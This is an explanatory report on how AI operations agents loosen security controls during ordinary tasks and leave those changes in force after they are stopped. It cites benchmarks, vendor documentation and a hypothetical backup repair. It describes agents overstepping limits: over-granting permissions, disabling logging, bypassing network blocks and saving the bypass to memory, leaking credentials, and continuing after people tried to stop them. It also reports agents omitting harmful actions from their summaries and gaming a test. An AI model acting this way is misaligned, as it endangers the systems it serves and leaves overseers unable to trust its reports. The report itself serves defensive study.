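# Weakened security settings left behind when an AI operations agent is stopped

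## What an operations agent changes and what stopping it does not undo

An operations agent is an AI agent that changes running computer systems through a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a cloud provider's interfaces, or the tools that put new software into service. Companies use such agents for work that administrators used to do by hand, like restarting a failed service or repairing a backup. An agent sometimes loosens a security setting to finish its task. If nobody tightens it again, the result is a leftover change, which is a change made by the agent that stays in force after the agent's activity ends.

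In this report, a halt is any end to the agent's run. An operator may press a stop button, a time limit or a crash may cut the run short, or the agent may declare the task done. The same weakened security setting remains in every case.

### Tools and credentials

An operations agent is a fairly simple program wrapped around a language model. The program sends the model a description of the situation, gets a command back, runs it, and sends the output to the model for the next step. The good or damage this loop can do depends on which commands the program can run and with whose permissions.

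Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft offers to customers of its Azure cloud, is a commercial example. According to Microsoft, it can run anything that a person could run with Azure's command-line tool. That includes the command that creates a role assignment, which gives an identity new permissions. The agent starts with read-only access, and a customer can extend it by assigning roles to the agent's managed identity, an account that belongs to the agent rather than to a person. If those roles don't permit an action, the agent can ask to use someone else's permissions. In Microsoft's example, a user asks a read-only agent to restart a service, and the agent requests an administrator's authorization.

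The run mode determines whether a person sees a change before it happens. In review mode, the agent proposes each change to Azure infrastructure and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents in production systems (the ones that serve real users), but autonomous mode is the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks.

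Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a similar product called AWS Ops Agent, formerly DevOps Agent. Customers can connect it to monitoring services, code repositories such as GitHub, and the pipelines that test and release code. It could not make changes until August 25, 2026, according to *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), a hands-on test from the same week. An operator must approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation.

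The permissions behind those credentials come from AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), which allows every action on every resource, except in nine identity and account services, where it allows little more than lookups. Takayama found this rather broad, but AWS treats it as an upper limit, and the agent operates well within it. In the test, the agent could not add a firewall rule allowing inbound traffic, because AWS's list of supported actions did not include that one, but it did add a network route.

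Many agents have no such guardrails. A general coding agent that an engineer starts on a server can usually do whatever the engineer's own account can do. In *InfraBench*, a benchmark of infrastructure agents, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. Each agent also had a shell, the tools that start and stop services, and SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote computer. No human intervened while the agents worked.

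In a cloud account, identity and access management (IAM) controls which identities, including agents, may do what to which resources. The standard rule for setting it up is least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs. The *least privilege* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies the rule to users and to processes that act on their behalf, which includes agents. AWS advises customers to begin with a minimum set of permissions and add more as necessary, because starting with broad permissions and tightening them later is less secure. An agent that widens a permission during a repair takes the less secure approach, and it can easily be stopped before the permission is tightened again.

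### Running processes and stored configuration

A process is a running program. When it ends, whatever it held in the computer's memory is gone. Configuration is stored data that other programs read to determine their behavior. It remains after the process that wrote it ends, just as a saved letter stays on the disk after the word processor closes.

An IAM policy still applies after the program that wrote it stops, whether that program was an AI agent or a person's script. On AWS, a policy is usually a short structured document that AWS stores and, as AWS explains, evaluates whenever an identity makes a request. The evaluation needs only the request and the policies that apply to it. Similarly, the network goes on applying firewall rules to traffic after the program that set them stops. SSH keys also keep working, because an authorized key is typically a line in a file that the server's login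 program reads when someone tries to connect.

Stopping an agent ends its running program. AWS runs customers' agents in a service called AgentCore, which gives each session its own small virtual machine. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session stops after 15 minutes without activity, when it reaches its maximum lifetime of 8 hours, on an explicit stop command, or after a failed health check. Customers can change both time limits. AWS then shuts down the virtual machine and wipes its memory. With no program left running, calls to the model end, and commands the agent had planned but not yet issued never run. Files on the machine's own disk are also lost unless the customer has set up storage that survives the session.

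The explicit stop command works immediately and cuts off any response the agent is still sending. AWS's *Stop a running session* recommends it for "proper resource cleanup", which a hurried operator could misread, because the phrase refers only to the session's own resources. The command does not undo a change the agent made to a firewall rule elsewhere in the account.

Microsoft's controls go further, but they are also aimed at the agent. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, stopping a published agent takes away its computing power and is reversible, while deleting it permanently removes the agent's own resources. For an active security threat, Microsoft tells administrators to stop the agent first and notify the owners afterwards. An administrator can also disable the agent's identity, which Microsoft says keeps the agent from signing in but leaves all the identity objects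 in place. These are sensible first moves against an agent that is still doing harm. But if the agent has already given another account access to the company's files, that account keeps its access even after the agent is deleted.

Stopping an agent may not stop a command it has already sent. AWS Systems Manager, a service that runs commands on servers remotely, lets an operator try to cancel one, but AWS warns that there is "no guarantee" that the command will end. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents call outside tools, a tool's server may ignore a cancellation that arrives after the work is finished, and the side that cancelled should ignore any late response. A message confirming that a rule has changed may therefore go unread, and an operator who stops an agent in the middle of a command cannot assume that the command failed.

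Temporary credentials don't limit how long a change lasts either. The credentials AWS issued for Takayama's approved change were valid only for that operation, but the route the agent created with them stays until someone removes it.

A person will often have to undo the agent's changes. Azure SRE Agent never runs delete or remove commands, and Microsoft says it sends users to the Azure portal for deletions. AWS's agent will not delete resources, even with an operator's approval. These limits are a good safeguard against an agent that might wipe a database. But withdrawing a role assignment on Azure requires a delete command, so the agent can grant a permission that it cannot take back.

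### An invented example: the failed backup

In a hypothetical example, a company's backup has failed, and at 14:00 an operator asks an agent to repair it. The agent works with an administrator's credentials and doesn't need approval for individual commands.

At 14:05 the agent gets an "access denied" error when the backup job tries to write to cloud storage. It gives the job's identity a policy that allows every storage action on every bucket (a container for stored files). At 14:09 it opens port 22, the default port for SSH logins, to all addresses on the internet. At 14:11 it adds an SSH key to the server. At 14:16, because the disk is nearly full, the agent turns off the server's audit logging to free space. At 14:20 it commits a script containing the database password to the team's shared code repository. At 14:22 the operator stops the agent.

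The backup works, and five weaknesses remain.

| Time | Change | What remains after 14:22 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | Policy allowing every storage action on every bucket | The backup job can read, overwrite or delete all of the company's stored files |
| 14:09 | Port 22 open to all addresses | Anyone on the internet can try to log in |
| 14:11 | New SSH key on the server | Whoever holds the matching private key can log in |
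| 14:16 | Audit logging off | The server keeps no record of who does what |
| 14:20 | Database password in a committed script | Everyone who can read the repository has the password |

Each change let the agent get past an obstacle, and all of them remain in effect without it. Stopping the agent at 14:10 would have prevented the last three changes but would not have undone the first two.

Under its standard policy, AWS's agent could not have attached the storage policy, and Takayama's test suggests that it would also have failed to open the port. Azure's agent could have made a change like the one at 14:05 if it had a role that lets it assign roles and was running in autonomous mode. The invented agent most resembles a general coding agent with an administrator's login.

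At 14:22 the operator has a latent exposure, which is a weakness that someone could use but that causes no visible fault. The backup runs, the website loads, and no alarm goes off. Visible damage is harm that shows at once, such as a deleted database or a failed service. The Stack describes two such cases from 2025. In July an agent from the software company Replit wiped the live database of Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, who reportedly rolled back the damage within a couple of hours. Later that year Amazon's coding agent Kiro wiped a production environment, which took down a cost-reporting service in China for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to user error and misconfigured access controls. Both incidents broke something that people were using, so somebody had a reason to fix it.

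Latent exposure should be measured by the exposure window, the time from when a weakness is created until it is closed. When the operator stops the agent, the storage policy has been in force for 17 minutes and the password has been in the repository for 2. All five windows remain open after the agent stops.

The password differs from the other four because it can be copied. It is a secret, meaning a password, token or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. Removing the script from the repository leaves the password in any copies that colleagues have already downloaded. The remedy is rotation, which means replacing the secret with a new one and disabling the old one.

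The operator could try to reconstruct the agent's changes from an audit log, which records who changed or accessed what, and when. NIST defines the term more broadly, as a chronological record of system activities. The agent switched off the server's own log at 14:16, but the cloud account keeps a separate one. On AWS this is CloudTrail, which records actions by users, roles and services, and AWS describes its event history as immutable. If the company's account were on AWS, the new policy and the open port would both appear there. The SSH key probably would not if the agent added it by editing a file on the server, because CloudTrail records requests to AWS, not activity inside a machine. The server's own log might have recorded that edit at 14:11, unless the agent deleted the old entries when it cleared space.

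The operator could also compare the system's current configuration with the one the company intended. Many teams practise infrastructure as code, which means they keep files that declare how their systems should be configured, and use tools to build the systems from those files and check for differences. A difference between the running configuration and the declared or approved one is called drift. If the company's files allow SSH logins only from the office network, the open port is drift, and a comparison would reveal it. The same comparison would miss the password, which was added to the repository in an ordinary commit.

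## Why agents loosen security while doing ordinary work

In the invented example, the agent weakened five settings even though nobody had attacked the company or asked for weaker security. Researchers testing real agents see much the same pattern, even on very simple tasks.

### From a blocked task to a loosened control

An agent usually loosens security while carrying out an ordinary request, such as repairing a backup or releasing a new version of a website, after a command fails. The failure may come from a security control working as intended, such as a storage service rejecting a write, or from something unrelated to security, such as a missing file or an overloaded server.

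When a missing permission blocks a task, an employee might ask a colleague for access, but an agent usually keeps going. It lists permissions, reads configuration files and tries other routes, and much of this is normal troubleshooting. The security problem arises when the agent finds a control it can change and loosens it more than the task requires. A broad change is useful when the error doesn't name the missing permission, because granting every permission will include the right one.

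The original command then succeeds, and the agent reports that the task is done. The output looks the same whether the agent granted one permission or all of them. Shen (2023) points out in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* that a system that grants too much access behaves normally, so nobody complains.

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) records how far one agent went to find a single value. A user asked for the value from a protected file and said one line would be fine. The agent could not read the file, which belonged to root. It searched the surrounding folders and learned from a log that it could use sudo, the Linux command that runs other commands with root's powers. It then printed all the settings and secrets in the program's environment instead of reading just the file. The output included the requested value and the researchers'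 OpenAI API key, which had nothing to do with the task. The agent answered the question correctly and changed no permissions.

### Anthropic's four causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behavior, in which the agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The second is a mistake about how far an action reaches. For example, an agent may assume that a shared resource exists only for testing. The third is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows them. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see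 this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Anthropic also keeps an internal log of incidents. In one, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking. In another, a pre-deployment check failed, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips verification. In a third, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness.

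These incidents could leave different things behind. The search for tokens leaves nothing in effect by itself, although any token the agent printed may survive in a log. Skipping the check can leave unverified software running. The uploaded token stays on the cluster and keeps working until somebody revokes it. Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents the log holds or how many sessions produced them, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

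Anthropic built an automatic classifier to stop such actions before they run. One group of its default blocking rules covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, including disabling logging, adding SSH keys, scheduling new jobs and changing the agent's own permission settings. This list closely matches the changes left behind in the invented example. The rules are weak evidence of how often agents take these actions, but they show that a major developer considers them likely enough to guard against.

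*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines overeagerness as exceeding the user's "effective mandate", meaning whatever a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorized. Most users never write that mandate down, and agents overstep more often when it is unwritten. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran Claude Code on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent overstepped in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of those without it. Across the models they compared, removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points.

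Given this, it seems sensible for an operator to write down the limits of every task. However, Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given explicit limits matches its actions to the text and stops working out the boundaries for itself. A benchmark that always states the limits will therefore make agents look safer than they are when a hurried operator types a one-line request.

Other measurements vary widely. *SNARE* (2026), which generates test scenarios automatically, found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. In one scenario, a routine data migration, all four of the agent and model pairs shown leaked production credentials. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked for unnecessary changes to a coding agent's working environment, such as installed packages or altered system settings. It found them in up to 53% of cases,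 but no agent exceeded 10% on tasks that only required writing code. The rate depends heavily on the task and on how strictly the judge, another language model, interprets "unnecessary".

### What agents do after an error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha and colleagues at Cornell University gave agents simple tasks, simulated an ordinary error in each, and recorded what the agents did next. The experiment involved no attacker. The researchers use "accidental meltdown" to mean unsafe or harmful behavior in response to a harmless error.

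They ran the agents in containers, isolated environments that behave like small separate computers, and simulated seven errors. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent took an action of medium or high severity.

| Task | Simulated error | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze an online data file | The server refuses, citing too many requests (error 429) | 91.7% |
| Report a value from a protected file | Only root may read the file | 89.4% |
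| Summarize a local file | The file does not exist | 80.6% |
| Summarize a local file | The agent's account may not read it | 80.0% |
| Analyze data on a personal website | The page does not exist (error 404) | 69.5% |
| Find details on a web page | Only part of the page arrives | 14.4% |
| Run a Python script | A library that the script needs is missing | 10.6% |

Most of the data came from four agent programs: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, Claw Code and the HAL Generalist Agent. The researchers mainly used GPT-5 and compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. They also did 80 pilot runs with Anthropic's Claude Code and Opus 4.8 model.

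Sorting the results produced 13 behaviors in five groups:

- Overreach in scope: searching the local machine, probing websites, reading unrelated local files, and disclosing personal data scraped from the web.
- Misleading reporting: false or unsupported claims.
- Unauthorized outreach: contacting third parties.
- Subverting boundaries: telling the user to weaken a control, getting round remote access limits, using elevated privileges, changing access controls, and weakening the security of a network connection.
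- Unauthorized access and disclosure: trying to open protected resources, and revealing private content.

Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (64.85%) contained at least one behavior of medium or high severity, and the affected runs averaged two such behaviors. The errors seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers applied the same grading to 406 successful runs without an error, they found one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. The graders flagged 66.8 of every thousand steps as harmful in the runs with errors, and 0.41 of every thousand in the runs without.

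The agents' final reports to the user omitted 41.0% of the medium- and high-severity behaviors that the agents carried out successfully. Newer models did not do better. GPT-5 disclosed 74.2% of the behaviors it carried out, while GPT-5.4 disclosed 44.0%. An operator who halts an agent and relies on its summary to find leftover changes would be working from an incomplete list.

More thinking did not help either, since meltdowns occurred at every reasoning-effort setting. Persistence seems to make things worse. In the pilot, a Claude Code mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal raised the number of medium- and high-severity behaviors from 39 to 52. In one of these runs, the agent met a network block, stopped, and noted the block in its project memory, which later sessions can read. When the goal mode prompted it to continue, it found a way around the block and saved working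 instructions for the bypass to the same memory. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. Nobody tested whether a later session would use them.

Jha and colleagues calculated that a limit of ten steps would have prevented 20.0% of the meltdowns but cut off 10.6% of the successful, error-free runs. A limit of three steps would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but cut off half of the successful runs.

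The headline rate depends on a strict view of authorization. In the protected-file task, the user asks for the value inside the file, and revealing it counts as disclosing private content under the grading rules, though some users would call it following instructions. The grader was a language model, but human experts agreed with its labels for 96.5% of a sample of 260 behaviors. The low rate in error-free runs shows that the grader was not flagging everything.

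### Lasting and momentary weakening

Many of these behaviors are over once the command that carries them out finishes. The group most relevant to leftover changes is behaviors that subvert boundaries. The next table shows the number of medium- and high-severity cases in 912 GPT-5 runs with a simulated error, and what would normally remain after the agent is stopped.

| Behavior | Cases | What normally remains after a halt |
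|---|---|---|
| Weakened connection security | 95 | Nothing, if the agent set it for one command |
| Unsafe instructions to the user | 75 | Whatever the user changes on the agent's advice |
| Use of elevated privileges | 66 | Nothing, unless the privileged command changed something |
| Getting round remote access limits | 65 | Usually nothing on the agent's machine |
| Changed access controls | 13 | The new permissions, or a copy that others can read |

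Weakened connection security usually means that the agent turned off the check that confirms a website's identity, or fell back to an unencrypted connection. In curl, a common download tool, one option turns off this certificate check for a single download. Someone on the network could read or alter the data during that download, but the next command checks certificates as before. The weakening lasts only if the agent writes the option into a script or configuration file. Of the 95 cases, 94 followed a 404 (page not found) or 429 (too many requests) error. Skipping the certificate check would not bring back a missing page, so the agents gave up a protection for very little chance of success.

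Access-control changes were rare, and all 13 followed one of two permission errors. Eight came when the agent's account could not read a file, and five came when only root could read it. GPT-5 met those errors in 144 runs, so there was about one case for every 11 runs. Ten of the 13 involved Magentic-One, so the agent program seems to matter as well as the model. The count includes attempts, so fewer changes may have taken effect.

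Agents used elevated privileges about five times as often as they changed access controls, probably because of how the test machines were set up. For the task with an unreadable file, the researchers had enabled sudo without a password, so an agent could read the file once without changing its permissions. An agent in a cloud account may have no such one-off option. If it can get past a refusal only by attaching a broader policy, that policy stays in place afterward.

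The 75 cases of unsafe advice are easy to overlook. In these cases, the agent changed nothing itself but told the user to weaken security, for instance by making a file readable to everyone or running the agent again as root. Most of these cases also followed permission errors. If the user complies, the change comes from a person's account, and the logs may not show that the agent advised it.

None of this gives a rate for operations agents at work. The tasks were reading files, fetching web pages and running a script, each with a single error. The containers had no cloud account, IAM policies or company firewall, so an agent could not have made the first two changes in the invented example. GPT-5, which supplied nearly half of the runs with errors, dates from 2025. Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the behaviors that can occur in real use. That is reasonable for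 the variety of behaviors but less certain for the rate, because a company may restrict its agents more tightly than the researchers did.

### Choosing more privilege than the task needs

An agent can also create exposure by picking a powerful tool when a narrower one would be enough. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios contains a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needs a higher-privilege tool.

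An agent's choice of tool is over-privileged when a lower-privilege tool could also do the job and the agent has not yet ruled it out. To test how failures affect this choice, the researchers made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns, enough to try all three lower-privilege tools before a higher-privilege one.

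Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10% overall. Infrastructure tasks, which cover cloud services and running servers, had some of the highest rates: 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 14.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.1% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The effect of failure is clearest in GPT-5.2. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 more after one narrow tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. A test of only its first choice would have missed about nine-tenths of these escalations.

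One of the benchmark's five risk types closely resembles the problem of leftover changes. Yang and colleagues call it temporal persistence, meaning that a model makes a permanent or long-lasting change when a temporary one would do. This was the worst category for both Claude 4.6 Sonnet (6.6%) and GPT-5.2 (16.5%), two of the three most careful models overall. The category has only 91 scenarios, so Claude's figure rests on about six of them. Still, models that rarely take administrator powers or skip a safety check may be somewhat less careful about how long a change lasts.

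Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably fix the problem. The researchers trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. This worked well, cutting one model's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's unnecessary use fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing a malicious request and choosing the narrower of two permitted tools appear to be separate skills. Training aimed at the second skill worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use from 64.9% to 27.0%. Written instructions to prefer low privileges also helped, but less so once the narrow tools began to fail.

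The benchmark's standard is strict, because an agent must try all three narrow tools before using a powerful one to meet it. An administrator with a service down might turn to the powerful tool after two failures. All the tools were simulated and the agents had permission to use every one, so the study measures a preference for powerful tools. Using such a tool leaves a change behind only when it alters something that persists.

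### Unauthorized changes in successful runs

An agent can complete its task correctly and still make changes it had no permission to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures this with SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of permitted changes. After a run, a program counts every change not on the list, except for a few bookkeeping entries, as collateral damage. It separately checks whether the agent achieved the goal. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent sends the reply and also comments on the linked internal ticket, it has achieved the goal but gone beyond the request.

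Eleven models each attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

Ambiguous requests inflate that last figure. In 45 of the tasks, the user's request fits more than one target and the agent is supposed to ask before changing anything, so any change counts as a violation. The goal check often has little to verify on these tasks. On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is the better estimate of how often an agent does the task but also changes something it shouldn't. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

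Success rates gave little indication of which models made unauthorized changes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 reached the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Unauthorized changes were also about twice as common when the target was connected to other items, such as a recurring meeting or a ticket in another system, as when it stood alone. Servers and cloud accounts have many such connections, but the benchmark includes no operations work, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* warns against applying its rates to other fields. Its method of checking for unauthorized changes as well as task success would transfer more easily, and a company that checks only whether the backup runs would miss a port the agent also opened.

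### Administrators over-grant too

People loosened security controls to get past errors long before AI agents did. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined how administrators respond when a system wrongly denies access to a legitimate user. The administrators often granted too much access, in many cases because they tried one change after another until the error went away. The study attributes this partly to error messages that give too little information about the cause.

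*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) cites earlier research in which administrators resolved 38.1% of access-denied problems with insecure changes that granted too much access. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people tend to bring problems they are stuck on, so the share among everyday fixes could be lower.

Shen and colleagues then tested the explanation with an experiment. They gave 32 professionals six real access problems in a file server and in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Half saw the software's original error messages, and the other half saw improved messages with details such as who had been refused, what they had tried to do, and which file or table was involved. Everything else was the same for both groups. The group with the original messages made 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts, and the group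 with the improved messages made one.

In one of the database problems, the user lacked a single uncommon privilege out of PostgreSQL's 12. From the original message, participants could tell only that the database had denied permission. Half of the group ended up granting all 12 privileges, some after first guessing at one or two. This can save time, because finding the missing privilege by guesswork can take a dozen tries, while granting everything takes one. An agent takes the same shortcut when it gives a backup job permission for every storage action on every bucket.

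A second experiment had a similar result. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, asked 20 professionals and graduate students to solve five access problems. Without help, 44.0% of their fixes were insecure, compared with 2.0% when they used a tool that listed possible changes and kept each one as narrow as it could. The researchers also blame time pressure and bad advice. In one forum thread about the Apache web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off access control altogether. Language models learn from public text that probably includes threads like this one, so agents may have picked up some of the same habits, though none of these studies tested that.

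Agents and administrators both have to remove an error, often with only a vague message to work from, and in both cases granting too much access still makes the error go away. But the studies of agents and the studies of administrators used different problems and defined mistakes differently, so their rates of mistakes can't be used to judge which group is more careful.

Agents seem to respond to error messages differently from human administrators. Better messages nearly eliminated over-granting among the administrators, which suggests they had mostly lacked information. The models in ToolPrivBench switched to more powerful tools after errors that had nothing to do with privileges. Clearer messages about permissions might therefore help agents less, but nobody has yet run the logging experiment with them.

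Agents also work faster than human administrators. The invented agent made five changes in 15 minutes, and a real one can make many more. These can include changes that fixed nothing, which stay in place unless someone reverses them. An administrator who tries three fixes in an afternoon has at least some chance of remembering the first two.

People can also reconsider afterwards, which an agent that has already halted cannot do. After the logging experiment, Shen and colleagues showed the improved messages to participants who had granted all privileges in the database problems. These participants recognized that they had granted too much and said they would have granted only what was necessary.

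## How a stop turns a temporary change into a lasting one

An agent that loosens a security setting may plan to tighten it again. In the invented example, the port the agent opened at 14:09 would matter much less if the agent closed it once the backup was running. If the agent is stopped first, the port is left open because no other program was going to close it.

### Open, work, close

An agent that needs temporary access opens it, does the work and then closes it. Because closing comes last, the agent may run out of time or budget, or the operator may lose patience and stop it, before it reaches that step.

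Suppose the invented agent had planned a 45-minute session and meant to close the port at minute 40. If the operator stops it before minute 9, the port never opens. If the operator stops it after minute 40, the port is already closed. A stop anywhere in the 31 minutes between leaves the port open. If the stop is equally likely to come at any moment of the session, the probability of that is

(40 − 9) / 45 = 31/45 ≈ 69%.

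The probability that a stop leaves the port open depends on how long it stays open, which can be much longer than the agent needs it. If the agent needed the port for five minutes and closed it at minute 14, the probability would fall to 5/45, or 11%. Leaving all the reversals until the end is risky, especially with several changes. Suppose the agent also changed the storage policy at minute 5, the SSH key at minute 11 and the logging at minute 16, and planned to reverse all four changes at minute 40. A random stop would then leave at least one change in force with probability 35/45, or 78%, and would leave 2.6 in force on average.

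Operators are more likely to stop an agent after seeing something alarming, so the timing of real stops isn't random. By the time they step in, the agent has probably begun to loosen security settings. Counting only stops after minute 9, the probability that the port is left open rises to 31/36, or 86%. A fixed time limit of 30 minutes would leave it open every time. All these figures also assume that an uninterrupted agent would remember to close the port.

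Software that involves no AI has the same problem. HashiCorp's tool Packer builds machine images, the templates from which a cloud provider starts new servers. According to HashiCorp's *Amazon instance-store* documentation, Packer creates temporary key pairs and firewall rules on AWS so it can access the server while building the image. If someone presses Ctrl-C during a build, Packer removes them. But Feng reported in *Packer plugin doesn't clean AWS resource when job is canceled* that cancelling a build in Jenkins, a system that runs automated jobs, left the keys, firewall rules and servers for someone to delete by hand.

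Wadia, Udell and colleagues (2019) point out in *Implementing AWS* that Packer can clean up only while it is running. They consider leftover keys and firewall rules less of an issue than leftover servers, because only the servers cost money. That makes sense for the budget, but a firewall rule that costs nothing won't show up on a bill, where someone might notice it. Van Gasse (2021), in *Randomly generated SSH key pairs left behind on AWS EC2*, found dozens of old Packer keys in one account. They were probably fairly harmless, since a key gives access only if a server still accepts it and someone has the private half.

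### Signals, forced kills and spent budgets

Linux stops a program by sending it a signal. A program can catch most signals with a handler, a function written in advance that runs when the signal arrives, according to the Linux manual page *signal(7)*. Ctrl-C sends SIGINT, and an ordinary request to terminate sends SIGTERM. A program can catch both and close what it opened before it exits. A forced kill sends SIGKILL, which no program can catch, block or ignore, so the program has no chance to clean up.

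Many systems signal a process to stop, then wait before killing it. According to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*, GitHub cancels a job by sending SIGINT, waiting 7.5 seconds, sending SIGTERM, waiting another 2.5 seconds, and then killing the process and everything it started. The job's author can mark cleanup steps to run even after a cancellation. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, waits 30 seconds by default before killing a container's processes, according to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*.

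Cleanup can fail even when it has been set up in advance. GitLab's *Race condition*, a bug report about a similar job runner, describes a cleanup script that should run after every cancelled job. If the job was slow to shut down, the runner could skip the script without telling the user.

A handler works for Packer because its programmers know in advance what Packer will create. An operations agent chooses its changes during the run, so usually nobody has written a handler that lists them. To reverse them, the program around the model has to call the model for each command in turn. GitHub's ten seconds might be enough for one call, but reversing four changes takes several. After a forced kill, no program is left to call the model.

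Exhausting a budget has much the same effect, although the program is still running. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers can cap the number of turns in Claude Code's agent loop, where a turn is one pass through the loop. If the cap doesn't leave one turn for the agent's closing message, the run ends with an error and "no final response". In Anthropic's example, an agent fixes some failing tests in four turns, and a cap of two would have stopped it before its first edit. If an agent reaches the cap after opening a port but before closing it, the port stays open and the operator gets an error code instead of a summary.

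The operator's options after a stop depend on which limit the agent hit. If it was a turn limit and the session accepts further messages, the count restarts with each message, so the operator can still ask the agent to undo its work. A spending cap covers the whole conversation, so once the agent reaches it, later messages also fail, including a request to close the port.

| How the run ends | Cleanup code written in advance | Cleanup that needs the model |
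|---|---|---|
| A signal the program can catch | Runs, if it finishes within the grace period | Runs only if the model answers in time |
| A forced kill | Does not run | Does not run |
| A turn or spending limit | Can run | Does not run without a new allowance |
| A crash | Usually does not run | Does not run |
| The agent declares the task done | Can run | Runs only if the agent thought of it before finishing |

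Some agent frameworks have no gentle way to stop an agent. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in multi-agent systems, compares their controls. Under A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, an attempt to cancel a task may fail. Microsoft's AutoGen interrupts some tools and lets others finish. CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and iterations, so an operator in a hurry would presumably have to kill the whole program.

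### Whether to let the agent tidy up

An operator who wants the port closed could tell the agent to close it and then stop. The agent's conversation is often the best available record of what it changed and why. But the operator may be stopping the agent because it has done something wrong, and letting it clean up would leave it with an administrator's credentials for several more minutes. A hard stop ends that risk immediately but leaves every change in place.

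An agent can do harm in those extra minutes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies failures between people and agents, includes cases in which an agent kept acting while people were trying to stop it. Stopping it later did not undo what it had already started.

The agent may also be bad at undoing its changes. In another case from the same paper, an agent exploring what it could do with a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. *RepoClean* (2026) tested coding agents on removing obsolete code and found that, even when explicitly told to clean up, they sometimes kept obsolete code or deleted code that the program still needed. One agent deleted a required part and then wrote a test to confirm that the part was gone, so the test passed even though the program was broken. The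 study did not cover security settings, but an agent could just as easily remove a firewall rule that the backup depends on and report success. Its report is a poor check in any case, since the agents in Jha and colleagues' experiment left many harmful actions out of theirs.

Linux can also pause a process with a signal called SIGSTOP, which no program can ignore either. The process stays frozen until another signal resumes it. During the pause, the agent can do nothing, and its conversation stays in memory for someone to look at. The port stays open, though, so a pause only helps if somebody closes it before the agent resumes.

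The reason for the stop should probably decide whether the agent cleans up first. If it has run out of time on a routine job, a short, supervised clean-up is reasonable. If it is doing harm, the operator should kill it first and look for leftover changes afterwards. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, similarly holds that checks should follow an emergency stop during AI testing rather than delay it. The operator doesn't have to choose between a clean-up and an immediate stop if the changes can be reversed without the agent, for instance because the access expires by itself. Restoring a saved copy of the agent doesn't reverse the changes, because, as *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes, it does not in general restore the outside systems that the agent changed.

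### Finished tasks leave changes too

Even an agent that is allowed to finish may not leave a clean system. InfraBench, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, is the best evidence on this for operations agents because it checks the system's state after the agent has finished. The researchers tested 18 configurations, each pairing an agent program with a model, on 12 tasks such as recovering a database or repairing a storage cluster. Each configuration attempted each task three times, always on a freshly built system. When the time budget ran out, typically after 30 minutes, the researchers froze the system and graded it.

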